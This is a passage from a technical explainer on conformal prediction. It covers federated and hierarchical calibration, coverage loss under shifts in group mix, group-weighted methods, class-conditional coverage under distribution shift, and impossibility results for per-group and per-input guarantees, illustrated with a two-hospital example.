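Fixing the number of data points per client can make overall coverage steadier. When the number of patients from each hospital is random, overall coverage has a standard deviation of about 0.95 percentage points across calibration sets of 1,000. With exactly 800 patients from A and 200 from B, the standard deviation falls to about 0.8 percentage points, because the hospitals' shares no longer vary. Survey statisticians fix the sample size in each stratum for the same reason.

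The bound from partial exchangeability is much tighter than one that ignores the clients, because it uses the fact that the test point has the same distribution as a whole block of the calibration data. Barber and Tibshirani prove a bound that ignores the clients, for independent calibration points that may each have a different distribution. If the test point is drawn from the average of these distributions, ordinary conformal prediction loses at most twice the average total variation distance between each distribution and that average in coverage. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) For the two hospitals, this allows a loss of 31 points, so it guarantees only 59% coverage.

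### The average is safe, but the clients are not

With matching weights, violating exchangeability lowers average coverage very little. But the theorem does not guarantee coverage for any single client. With 800 points from hospital A and 200 from hospital B, overall coverage stays near 90% and coverage in hospital B stays near 57%, as when the data were exchangeable. Raising the rank by a few places hardly changes either figure.

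The image-classification test by Wen and colleagues shows the same pattern. It used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Five clients held two classes each, with 5,000 calibration images in total. At a 90% target, the ordinary pooled threshold covered 90.1% of test images and the method of Lu and colleagues covered 90.2%. Across four overlapping groups of images, defined by the label the model predicted, coverage ranged from 85.5% to 93.6% with the ordinary threshold and from 85.6% to 93.6% with the method of Lu and colleagues.

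### A test point from one known client

If hospital B applies the pooled threshold to its own patients, the test point's client is no longer random, and average coverage over both hospitals is of little use to hospital B. The only remaining guarantee is the worst-case bound for a group of its size, which is about 50% coverage for a client with a fifth of the weight.

Hospital B's patients are still exchangeable with its own calibration data, so it can calibrate on that data alone, which *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018) lists as one valid approach. With 200 points, hospital B would use the 181st smallest of its own scores, and its coverage would be 181/201, just over 90%. The drawback is that the threshold would be based on 200 points instead of 1,000.

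A threshold calibrated on one client's data does not give the intended coverage for the others. Lu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs. They gave 20 clients five classes each and trained a small neural network across all the clients. They then used one client's data to set thresholds for coverage targets from 50% to 90%. These thresholds gave the intended coverage for that client's test images but too little for the test images of all clients together. The client had calibration data for only five of the 100 classes, so its scores did not measure the model's errors on the other 95.

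Averaging the clients' separate thresholds doesn't work either. Lu and colleagues tried this on photographs of 114 skin conditions and found the result biased, with incorrect coverage at the lower targets. The 90% point of a mixture is generally not the average of its components' 90% points. For the two hospitals, the separate thresholds of 1.645 and 4.935 average 3.29, which would cover 94.5% of all patients. The correct pooled threshold is 2.37. Weighting the average by hospital size gives 2.30 and coverage of 89.4%, which is closer but still too low. In Lu and colleagues' test, the server also estimated the pooled threshold directly from a compact summary of all the scores, and the resulting coverage closely matched that of a centrally computed threshold.

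Lu and colleagues also found that differences between clients during training lead to larger prediction sets. They compared a network trained on clients with different classes to one trained on clients with a random mix of classes. According to their figure caption, the first network gave larger sets. Their text reports average sizes of 7.5 and 21.1 labels but assigns the larger number to the random mix, which looks like a slip. Elsewhere in the paper, the standard federated model for CIFAR-100 needs 17.3 labels on average for 90% coverage, and a centrally trained model needs 4.8.

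These experiments date from 2023 and used small image classifiers, so the set sizes are mainly of historical interest. The experiments are also a weak test of the theorem. Lu and colleagues report coverage of 90% or 91% on every dataset, against a target of 90%, but they split the held-out images at random into calibration and test sets. If that split ignored the clients, the two sets were fully exchangeable, and the ordinary rank would also have given valid coverage.

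### Points that share an influence

Points from the same client may also depend on each other. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) gives the example of a study that samples classrooms in a city and then several children in each. Children in one classroom share a teacher, so their test scores are likely to be correlated.

Sharing a teacher does no harm if the test child comes from one of the sampled classrooms and is exchangeable with the children already sampled there. The teacher affects the test child in the same way, and partial exchangeability allows dependence within a classroom. Exchangeability fails when the test child comes from a different classroom. Two calibration children may have the same teacher, but none of them shares a teacher with the test child, so swapping the test child with a calibration child changes the joint distribution.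 Exchangeability can also fail within one client. If a hospital calibrates on images from a faulty scanner and then replaces the scanner, the fault affects the old images but not the new ones.

Dependence can make a large calibration set much less informative than it looks. Suppose five schools supply 200 pupils each and, as an extreme case, all pupils at a school have the same nonconformity score. For a 90% target, the usual threshold is the 901st smallest of the 1,000 scores, which is the highest of the five schools' scores. If the schools are a random sample, a sixth school has a one-in-six chance of scoring higher, so coverage for its pupils is only 5/6, or about 83%.

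If the classrooms are themselves a random sample, they are still exchangeable with each other, as are the children within each classroom. Lee and colleagues call this hierarchical exchangeability and use it to derive a method that covers a child from a new classroom with probability at least 1 − α. When no scores tie, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 2/(K + 1), where K is the number of calibration classrooms. Adding more children from the same classrooms does not tighten this limit.

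*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that the condition also restricts group sizes, because exchangeable classrooms must have exchangeable sizes. Calibrating only on large classrooms and then predicting for small ones would violate the condition.

A simpler remedy, listed in the review *Conformal Prediction* (2024), is to pick one child at random from each classroom and apply ordinary conformal prediction to those children. No two calibration points then share a classroom, so the ordinary guarantee holds for a child from a new classroom. But this discards most of the data. In the example with five schools, it would leave five calibration points, too few for a finite threshold at a 90% target.

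## What happens when the mix of groups changes after calibration?

The 90% average for groups A and B holds only while new patients arrive in the same 80/20 mix as the calibration data. A health service may later open a clinic in a district where group B is more common. Patients within each group are similar to earlier ones, but the deployment mix (the groups' shares among test points) differs from the calibration mix. The pooled threshold no longer guarantees 90% coverage, even on average across all patients.

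Let λ_g be group g's share of the deployment mix. With unlimited calibration data, overall coverage is

Σ λ_g F_g(q),

but q still solves Σ p_g F_g(q) = 1 − α for the old shares p_g. Nothing forces the first sum to equal 1 − α as well.

| Group B's share of new patients | Overall coverage at the old threshold of 2.37 | Threshold that restores 90% overall | Group B's coverage at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
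| 5% | 96.2% | 1.77 | 44.6% |
| 20% (as calibrated) | 90% | 2.37 | 57.1% |
| 50% | 77.7% | 3.85 | 80.0% |
| 100% | 57.1% | 4.935 | 90% |

Every ten-point rise in group B's share lowers overall coverage by 4.1 points, because the old threshold covers group B 41 points less often than group A. If it covered both groups equally, changing the mix would not affect overall coverage. A shift towards group A raises coverage and leaves the intervals wider than they need to be.

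Recalibrating for the new mix corrects only the average coverage. When the groups are split 50/50, the new threshold of 3.85 gives group A 99.99% coverage and group B about 80%.

The guarantee for pooled federated data also holds only if the deployment mix is close to the calibration mix. Short descriptions sometimes leave out this condition. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) describes the method as valid if "the test distribution is a mixture of the calibration distributions". A 50/50 mix of hospitals A and B is such a mixture, but the pooled threshold covers only 77.7% of its patients.

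### How much coverage can an unknown shift cost?

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, bound the loss for data with any joint distribution at all. Their bound again uses the total variation distance, which for two distributions P and Q is

d(P, Q) = max |P(E) − Q(E)| over all events E.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the scores of groups A and B, the event whose probability differs most is a score of at most 1.57. Its probability is 88% in group A and 40% in group B, so the distance is 0.48.

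The method gives each calibration point i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the user must fix in advance. The test point has weight 1. Dividing by the total gives w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + Σ wⱼ). The threshold is the score at which the accumulated weight, counted from the smallest score up, reaches 1 − α. Now let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the list of all n + 1 scores and the same list after the test score has traded places with score i. Then

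coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ.

If every dᵢ is small, the test point is about as likely to fall above the threshold as any calibration point would be in its place, and the points above the threshold carry at most α of the total weight. When the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee. The bound also applies to ordinary conformal prediction, which is the case where all weights equal 1.

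For independent data, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of score i and the test score. When the mix moves from 80/20 to 50/50, that distance is 0.3 × 0.48 ≈ 0.145, because 30% of the probability moves from one group to the other. The bound allows a loss of up to 29 points, while the actual loss is 12.3.

The bound is loose partly because it allows each calibration point to have its own distribution. Here the calibration points share one distribution and only the test point's differs. Because the test point is drawn independently, this difference can change the probability of any event by at most 0.145, so coverage falls by at most 14.5 percentage points.

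The rest comes from the distance itself, which measures the largest difference in the probability that two distributions assign to any event. Coverage concerns only one event, that the score is at or below the threshold. The distance also doesn't show whether coverage rises or falls, so when group B's share falls to 5%, the general bound allows a loss of about 15 points, although coverage rises by six.

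Measuring distances between the raw data instead of the scores makes the bound much looser. Suppose a second hospital uses another brand of monitor and the records name the brand. The two hospitals' records then never overlap, so their distance is 1, even if the model ignores the brand and the scores have identical distributions. Barber and colleagues therefore stress that distances should be measured between scores.

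Weights help when the user knows roughly which calibration points resemble the test point. If the mix drifts over time, recent patients are a better guide than earlier ones, and each point can have 0.99 times the weight of the next. If the distribution changes abruptly and then stays the same for 300 points, coverage falls below its target by at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percentage points. But the calibration weights never add up to more than 99, however far back the records go, so the threshold is noisier.

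Barber and colleagues tried these weights on electricity transfers between two Australian states from 1996 to 1999, refitting the model for each prediction. At a 90% target, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of the values and the weighted method 89.0%, with intervals about 7% wider. When they shuffled the data at random to make it exchangeable, the two methods covered 89.9% and 90.8%.

### Reweighting for a known mix

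If the deployment mix is known and only the mix has changed, no guesswork about weights is necessary. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, give each calibration score a weight that depends on its group:

1. Count the calibration scores n_k in each group k.
2. Give each score in group k the weight λ_k/n_k, so that the group's total weight is its deployment share.
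3. Sort all the scores and add up the weights from the smallest score. The threshold is the first score at which the sum reaches 1 − α.

Each weight is proportional to the group's deployment share divided by its calibration share. With 800 calibration patients from group A, 200 from group B and a 50/50 deployment mix, a score from group B counts four times as much as one from group A. As the calibration set grows, the threshold approaches 3.85. The method still uses one threshold for everyone, so it works even if a test patient's group is unknown.

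For fixed group sizes, the guarantee is

coverage ≥ 1 − α − max λ_k/n_k,

where the maximum is over groups that have calibration data. In the example the largest ratio is 0.5/200, so coverage is at least 89.75%. The proof has three steps:

1. If the test point comes from group k, its score is exchangeable with that group's calibration scores. Swapping it with one of them doesn't change the chance of coverage.
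2. The swap replaces one score of weight λ_k/n_k. This lowers the threshold no further than adding the largest such weight to α would.
3. Coverage is therefore at least the total weight of the calibration scores at or below the threshold for this larger α. By the way the threshold is chosen, that weight is at least 1 minus the larger α.

The guarantee also holds when group sizes are random, with the expected value of the largest ratio in place of the ratio itself.

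The smallest group can determine how much coverage is lost, even if all the others are large. Bhattacharyya and Barber construct a case in which the threshold always falls among the scores of the smallest group. With five equally weighted groups, a target of 80% and one calibration point in that group, coverage is exactly 70%, no matter how many points the other four have. They expect such cases to be rare in practice and the average group size to matter more.

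Earlier guarantees for weighted conformal prediction were far weaker here because they subtracted the full error in the estimated weights from the guaranteed coverage. With ten equally common groups and 1,000 calibration points, they allow a loss of about 4 percentage points, while the new bound allows about 0.1.

The deployment shares may be estimates. If a hospital knows the groups of m new patients, but not their outcomes, and uses the shares it observes among them, the coverage guarantee falls by at most another 1/(m + 1). With 50 such patients and a true 50/50 mix, the estimated share has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, yet the extra loss is under 2 points. It is this small because the next patient is exchangeable with these 50, so overestimates and underestimates of a group's share largely cancel on average. A hospital that estimates the shares once and keeps using them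 does not benefit from this averaging. If 20 of its 50 patients belong to group B, it will calibrate for a 60/40 mix and cover 87.5% of future patients.

Someone who knows only a range for the mix can use the largest threshold that any mix in the range requires. If group B's share is between 20% and 50%, that threshold is 3.85. If any mix is possible, it is 4.935, group B's own threshold, which covers at least 90% of each group. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that coverage within every category implies coverage under any change in the categories' shares, but that keeping the sets small then requires many observations in each category.

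None of this works for groups that are common at deployment but missing from the calibration data. If such groups make up 6% of new patients, the method can still reach a 90% target overall by covering 95.7% of the rest. Once their share exceeds α, the threshold is infinite. Bhattacharyya and Barber prove that in that case, for numerical outcomes, any method that guarantees coverage whatever the groups' distributions are must produce prediction sets with infinite expected length.

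### A client never seen before

At a new hospital with no calibration data, every case comes from a group missing from the calibration set. Useful predictions there require an assumption that connects the new hospital to those already in the data. One such assumption is hierarchical exchangeability, which treats the new hospital as another draw from the same population of hospitals.

Lee and colleagues derive hierarchical conformal prediction from this assumption. Each of the K calibration clients gets a total weight of 1/(K + 1), split equally among its scores. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an imaginary infinite score, and the threshold is again the point at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. If the new client's scores were known, the test score would be equally likely to belong to any of the K + 1 clients. Because they are unknown, the method uses the worst case and treats them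 as infinite.

The effective sample size is thus the number of clients. Finite scores carry a total weight of K/(K + 1), and the threshold is finite only if this is at least 1 − α. At α = 0.1, this requires at least nine clients, and with exactly nine the threshold is the largest score of any patient. Adding more patients per client does not reduce the number of clients needed. In the earlier example of five schools, where all pupils within a school had the same score, ordinary calibration gave 83% coverage for a sixth school. Hierarchical conformal prediction returns an infinite threshold, which is useless but avoids overstating what can be inferred from five schools.

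Lee and colleagues compared this method with older ones in simulations that had an 80% target and used half of the groups for calibration. One alternative omits the infinite score. Another keeps only one random point per group.

| Method | 10 calibration groups of 2: coverage | Interval width | 50 calibration groups of 5: coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 85.5% | 5.42 | 81.3% | 3.84 |
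| Equal weights without the infinite score | 76.6% | 4.36 | 79.5% | 3.69 |
| One point per group | 81.8% | 4.82 | 80.5% | 3.85 |

Omitting the infinite score lowers coverage by at most (1 − α)/(K + 1), which matters when there are few groups but hardly at all when there are 50. Keeping one point per group gives coverage closest to the target, but the result depends heavily on which points are kept. With 50 groups, its coverage had a standard deviation of about 5.6 percentage points across simulations, compared with 3.1 for the hierarchical method.

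The guarantee averages over new clients, counting each once regardless of size. If one hospital in five resembles hospital B and the rest resemble hospital A, a threshold calibrated on many hospitals will again be near 2.37, and a new hospital like B will get about 57% coverage.

### When the scores change within each group

All the remedies that adjust for the mix assume that each group's score distribution stays the same. Two 2026 studies examine what happens to individual classes when that distribution changes.

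In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) tested the vision-language model families CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. These models classify an image by matching it to short text descriptions, so they can handle classes they weren't specifically trained on. Sharma and Dutta set thresholds on half of the 50,000 validation photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, then applied them to ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. Both sets have about 50 images per class, so the mix of classes did not change. The score was the sum of the model's probabilities from its top label down to the candidate label.

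At a 90% target, coverage of the drawings was about 86% for all three families, but 10–12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had 0%. Chance cannot explain this, because with 50 images per class and true coverage of 90%, practically no class would fall below 70%. Part of the problem existed before the shift, since even on ordinary photographs the pooled threshold covered the worst class only about 20% of the time.

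The table gives the results for CLIP. Conf-OT adjusts the scores using unlabelled images from the new setting.

| Threshold | Information about the drawings | Overall coverage | Worst class | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, from photographs | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| One per class, from photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Pooled, with Conf-OT | Unlabelled images | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
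| One per class, from drawings | Labelled images | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Sharma and Dutta describe the 75% in the last row as still below the target, but the shortfall may be mostly noise. If 1,000 classes each had 50 test images and a true coverage of 90%, the lowest measured coverage would be about 74% by chance alone.

Separate thresholds calibrated on photographs failed because they were nearly unrelated to the thresholds needed for drawings, with rank correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. A class's coverage correlated with the model's accuracy on drawings of that class (about 0.7), but almost not at all with its accuracy on photographs of the class. Larger models didn't help much. The largest SigLIP model classified 73% of the drawings correctly but still left 11% of classes below 70% coverage. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% didn't help much either. CLIP's sets then had 453 labels on average,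 and the worst class reached only 31% coverage.

These are failures of particular methods, but *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method can work for every shift if the new images are unlabelled. Suppose the new images include many ambiguous drawings, to which the model gives a low probability of "wolf". The wolf class needs a high threshold if they are wolves, but can keep a low one if they are dogs. The unlabelled drawings look the same in both cases, so any method must return the same sets in both. It will either miss too many wolves in the first case or add "wolf" needlessly in the second.

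The theorem concerns unrestricted shifts. When only the mix of classes changes, each class keeps its score distribution, so its old threshold stays valid. In a controlled test, Han and colleagues found coverage close to the target in every class. But unlabelled data alone can't show which kind of shift has occurred.

Their experiments on real shifts had correspondingly mixed results. In each cell below, the first figure is for a pooled threshold and the second is for one threshold per class, both calibrated on the old data. The "weakest tenth" is the average over the 10% of classes with the lowest coverage.

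| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Weakest tenth | Worst class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human actions, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| Recorded human actions, different dataset | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0% → 0.1% | 0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Small photographs, then corrupted ones | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
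| Clip art, then photographs | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| Sketches, then photographs | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

In the fourth row, the pooled threshold covered one class only 19% of the time, even though overall coverage was eight points above the target. Separate thresholds calibrated on the old data corrected most of that shortfall but did not help with the second shift. In the last row, they raised coverage for the worst class, but they lowered it in the weakest tenth and nearly tripled the size of the prediction sets.

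Han and colleagues also calculate how many new labels are needed. They want 95% confidence that the thresholds actually chosen give every class at least 90% coverage at once, which is stricter than requiring that coverage on average over calibration sets. For K classes and a permitted failure probability δ, a finite threshold in each class requires at least log(δ/2K)/log(1 − α) labels per class, rounded up. With 60 classes, that is 74 per class, or 4,440 in total, compared with nine per class for the ordinary method. With two groups, it would be 42 per group.

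A finite threshold can still be much too high. The number of labels per class needed to bring every threshold within ε of its ideal value grows in proportion to log K/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many labels. In the experiment with recorded actions and new people, the stricter method produced sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary separate thresholds when each class had 79 labels, and still 2.25 times as large when each had 149. If labels come from a random stream of cases rather than class by class, rare classes require even more labelling, because about 100 cases must be labelled to get one from a class that makes up 1% of the stream.

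## Can coverage be guaranteed for every group, or for every individual?

The usual guarantee allows group B's coverage to be 57% because it averages over all patients. A stronger guarantee would average only over patients who share something, such as their group or every detail of their records. Without assumptions about the data's distribution, some of these guarantees are easy to achieve, but others can be met only with useless prediction sets.

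### What a guarantee can hold fixed

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) classifies guarantees by what they hold fixed. A guarantee can either average over or hold fixed each of three things: the training and calibration data, the test input, and the true label. This gives eight kinds of validity, and the table shows the four simplest.

| Held fixed | What 90% coverage then means | Possible without assumptions about the distribution? |
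|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% on average over calibration sets and test points | Yes, with ordinary conformal prediction |
| The training and calibration data | 90% for the threshold actually in use | Nearly, for most calibration sets |
| The true label | 90% within each class | Yes, with a separate threshold for each class |
| The exact test input | 90% for every exact input | Only for inputs that have positive probability |

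The other four combine these conditions. If all three are fixed, nothing is random, so each set either contains the truth or does not.

With a large calibration set, ordinary conformal prediction automatically comes close to the second guarantee, but it does not achieve the third. Vovk applied a pooled threshold to a spam filter with a target miss rate of 5%. Averaged over eight random splits, the prediction sets missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. Separate thresholds for the two classes brought both rates to just over 5%.

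### Why no method can cover every exact input

An atom is a single input value with positive probability. If a hospital records only sex and smoking status, each combination that occurs is an atom, and the hospital can calibrate on earlier patients with the same combination. If it also records weight to unlimited precision, no two patients match exactly.

Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), proved that useful pointwise coverage guarantees are impossible for inputs that are not atoms, where an atom is an input that has positive probability on its own. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution. If the outcome is a number, the method's prediction sets have infinite expected length at almost every input that is not an atom. In classification, each label must appear in the set at almost every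 such input with probability at least 1 − α, so with ten labels and a 90% target, the set contains at least nine labels on average. Both results hold even for distributions where prediction is easy.

A method that ignores the data does just as well. It returns the set of all possible answers with probability 1 − α and an empty set otherwise.

*Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (Vovk, 2024) gives an example of the problem. Suppose 99 labelled examples all have different inputs, and in every one the outcome y equals the input x. For a new input, ordinary conformal prediction can return the single answer y = x with 95% confidence, because any other outcome would make the new example the only one of the 100 where y differs from x. But if all the inputs are held fixed, we can conclude nothing about the new outcome, because no earlier example had that input and the outcome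 there could have any distribution.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, turn this idea into a short proof. For K possible labels, it runs as follows:

1. Take any distribution P and an input x₀ that P can produce but that is not an atom.
2. Define a second distribution that is the same as P except that all K labels are equally likely at x₀.
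3. Under either distribution, the labelled data include x₀ with probability zero. The data therefore look the same in both cases, and so do the sets that the method returns at x₀.
4. The guarantee also applies to the second distribution, so the set at x₀ must contain a randomly chosen label with probability at least 1 − α. A set of m labels contains it with probability m/K. The average set must therefore have at least (1 − α)K labels, even when the data come from P.

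For numerical outcomes, the second distribution makes every value in an interval of length M equally likely at x₀. The expected length of the prediction set at x₀ is then at least (1 − α)M, and M can be as large as we like.

This proof assumes that the guarantee holds at every input the distribution can produce. If the guarantee is allowed to fail on a set of inputs with probability zero, changing the outcome at one point is not enough. The proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman instead change the outcome throughout a small region. If the region has a probability of one in a million, a sample of 1,000 examples misses it 99.9% of the time, so the sample cannot rule out unusual behaviour there.

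Coverage at every input is possible with assumptions about the distribution. As Tibshirani and colleagues point out, the textbook prediction interval for linear regression has finite length and exact coverage at every input. It assumes that the average outcome is a linear function of the input and that the errors are normal with the same variance everywhere. Under these assumptions, data at other inputs are informative about the outcome at x₀. If the assumptions are wrong, the guarantee fails. In the two-group example, a regression that assumed equal variances would estimate a standard deviation of 1.61 for everyone, and its 90% intervals would cover 62% of group B.

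A weaker assumption is that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input. Under such conditions, the coverage of Lei and Wasserman's method approaches the target at every input as the sample grows. With a finite sample, the method guarantees only average coverage, overall and within each cell of a fixed partition of the inputs.

### What average coverage implies for individuals

The ordinary guarantee still limits how many people can have very low pointwise coverage. Colombo (2026) proves in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that for any share δ, at least 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. At a 90% target (α = 0.1), at least half of all patients have pointwise coverage of 80% or more, and at least four in five have 50% or more. The same argument gives the lowest possible coverage of a group.

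This is consistent with the impossibility result, because the bound is zero once δ is as small as α. Up to a tenth of patients could therefore have no coverage, and we could not tell from the bound which patients they are.

Colombo gives another bound that uses the variance V of coverage across inputs. At least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of at least 1 − α − √(V(1 − δ)/δ). In the two-group example, the standard deviation of coverage is 16.5 percentage points. For δ = 0.2, the bound is therefore 57.1%, which equals group B's coverage, while the simpler bound is 50%. But V is normally unknown, and using its largest possible value gives a bound no better than the simpler one whenever the simpler one is above zero.

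### Every group above a minimum size

A less demanding goal is to guarantee coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, but not for smaller ones. Barber and colleagues study this guarantee for all such groups at once, including groups nobody has specified.

Ordinary conformal prediction achieves at least 1 − α coverage for every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population if its miscoverage level is set to αδ instead of α, because a group's share times its miss rate cannot exceed the overall miss rate.

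With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, αδ is 0.005, so every patient gets a 99.5% interval instead of a 95% one. For normally distributed errors, this widens the interval by 43%, from ±1.96 to ±2.81 standard deviations. A finite threshold also requires at least 199 calibration points, compared with 19 for a 95% interval. In the two-group example, guaranteeing 90% coverage for every group that makes up at least 20% of the population requires 98% coverage overall. This raises the pooled threshold from 2.37 to about 4.935, the value group B needs, which is three times as large as group A's.

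Barber and colleagues also prove that no method can do essentially better. Let L(t) be the shortest average length that sets with overall coverage t could have if the distribution were known. When the inputs have no atoms, any method with the guarantee has an expected length of at least the smallest value of

(1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ), for c between 0 and 1.

The case c = 1 is the simple method above, with the best possible intervals. Smaller values of c give a variant with even wider intervals that sometimes returns an empty set at random. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.1 and normal errors of equal variance, the variant doesn't help, and the minimum is again ±2.81 standard deviations.

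The proof depends on how many groups the guarantee includes:

1. Draw a very large pool of patients from the distribution. Because the inputs have no atoms, no two patients in the pool have the same input.
2. Mark the patients whose outcomes are the most extreme for their inputs, a share δ of the pool. Since each input belongs to only one patient, a list of inputs is enough to define this group.
3. Sampling from the pool is itself a distribution to which the guarantee applies. The method must therefore cover at least 1 − α of the marked group.
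4. If the pool is large enough, a sample from it almost never contains the same patient twice, so it looks like a sample from the original distribution. The method must therefore cover at least 1 − α of extreme outcomes there too.

In the numerical example, the method must cover 95% of even the most extreme tenth of outcomes. It can miss only 5% of that tenth, which is 0.5% of all outcomes.

### Restricting the groups

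The marked group in this proof consists of patients who happened to have extreme outcomes, and few people would ask for a guarantee for such a group. Barber and colleagues therefore restrict the guarantee to a chosen family of groups, such as all groups of patients with similar records.

How much this helps depends on the family's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the family can shatter. A family shatters a set if, for every subset, some group in the family contains all the points in that subset and none of the set's other points.

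The family of groups "everyone older than t", for any age t, can shatter one patient, since the cut-off can include or exclude them, but not two patients of different ages, because no cut-off includes the younger and excludes the older.

| Family of groups | VC dimension |
|---|---|
| Everyone older than some age | 1 |
| Everyone between two ages | 2 |
| Everyone within some distance of a point, with d numerical features | d + 1 |
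| A fixed list of K groups | At most log₂ K |
| Every possible group | Unlimited |

The proof uses the fact that a family of groups able to shatter the whole pool contains a group for any pattern of extreme outcomes. Barber and colleagues show that a pool of 2n + 2 patients is enough when there are n labelled examples. If the family shatters almost every set of that size, the restricted guarantee requires prediction sets as large as those needed to cover all groups. This result assumes the guarantee holds for all exchangeable data, a slightly stronger requirement than holding for all i.i.d. data. With 1,000 labelled examples, the family of groups within some distance of a point is already too rich when there are 2,001 features.

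For simpler families, they compute a threshold for each sufficiently common group and give each patient the largest threshold among that patient's groups. If the VC dimension is small compared with δn/log²n, where n is now the number of calibration points, the intervals are close to those the same rule would give if the distribution were known. With δ = 0.1 and 10,000 calibration points, δn/log²n is about 12, though this is only a rough guide because the theorem leaves its constants unspecified. The gap between the two results is wide, and neither covers a family with a VC dimension of, say, 1,000.

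### Why named groups escape the impossibility

A short list of named groups has a very small VC dimension. Even 1,024 groups have a dimension of at most 10. The impossibility proof also fails to apply to them for a more direct reason, which is that any change in how a group's outcomes behave also changes the calibration data. Among 1,000 calibration patients, for example, about 200 belong to group B. Lei and Wasserman make the same point about dividing the inputs into cells, noting that a cell with positive probability provides repeated observations, unlike a single point.

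A new patient from group B is exchangeable with those 200, so exact finite-sample coverage is possible for the group. Separate thresholds achieve this for groups that do not overlap, and other methods extend it to overlapping groups. Vovk allows the groups to depend on the training data, but they must be fixed before anyone looks at the calibration data. If someone defined a group by picking out calibration patients with unusually small scores, the threshold would be too low for new patients in that group.

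Dividing the data into ever finer groups doesn't lead to individual guarantees, because the groups eventually have too few calibration points. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups. At a 90% target, each group needs at least nine calibration points for a finite threshold, so all the groups together need at least 9,216, even if the points are divided equally. With 20 features, the minimum is over nine million.

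### Limiting how much coverage varies

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose a guarantee stronger than average coverage but weaker than coverage at every input. It is based on local miss rates, each a weighted average around a chosen input, the centre, with closer inputs counting for more. The user chooses the weight functions and a distribution over them, for example by drawing the centres at random from unlabelled patients.

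If A is the local miss rate for a randomly chosen weight function, the guarantee for a whole number k is

(average of Aᵏ)^(1/k) ≤ α.

For k = 1, the guarantee limits only the average local miss rate. For k = 2, the squared average plus the variance of the local miss rates must be at most α², so the more the rates vary, the lower their average must be. As k grows, the guarantee comes closer to requiring every local miss rate to be at most α.

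A² is hard to estimate because each input has only one outcome. Lee and Ren assign two calibration points to each randomly drawn weight function and check whether the prediction sets miss both outcomes. Because the points are independent, the weighted frequency of double misses estimates the average of A². The method then picks the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate, plus a correction for finite data, at or below α².

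The method requires i.i.d. data and bounded weight functions, but the data can follow any distribution. The exact theorem scales each weight function by a constant estimated from the training data, so its local miss rates differ slightly from true weighted averages.

With α = 0.1 and k = 2, at most a quarter of the local miss rates can be 20% or higher. With k = 3, at most an eighth can be. Lee and Ren describe this as a statement about coverage given the test input, but it applies to averages over a neighbourhood, not to exact inputs.

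The method still uses one threshold for everyone, so it raises coverage in difficult regions by widening every set. Suppose that, in the two-group example, the weight functions pick out the groups in proportion to their size and calibration data are unlimited. For k = 2, the threshold rises from 2.37 to 3.65, which raises group B's coverage from 57% to 78% and brings overall coverage to 95.5%. For k = 5, group B's coverage would reach 86%.

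Lee and Ren simulated a similar case with an 80% coverage target and noise that was five times as large for a fifth of the inputs. When the score was the absolute residual, ordinary conformal prediction had high miss rates for some inputs, and their method lowered those rates by using wider intervals. When the score adapted to the noise, both methods gave similar intervals. They also used real data to predict the age of abalone, a type of shellfish, from body measurements. Estimated local miss rates were below the target almost everywhere with their method, but not with ordinary conformal prediction.

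They recommend k = 2 because larger values require far more data. Even with constant weights, the correction for finite data alone requires at least 100 pairs of points when α = 0.1 and k = 2. For k = 5, it requires 100,000 sets of five, or half a million calibration points.

### Two opposite misreadings

In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman describes two errors in medical papers, one of which is that some enthusiasts present conformal prediction as a source of individual guarantees. Her example is a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that credits it with "personalized measures of uncertainty". A prediction set can depend on the patient's record, but this does not guarantee 90% coverage for any particular patient.

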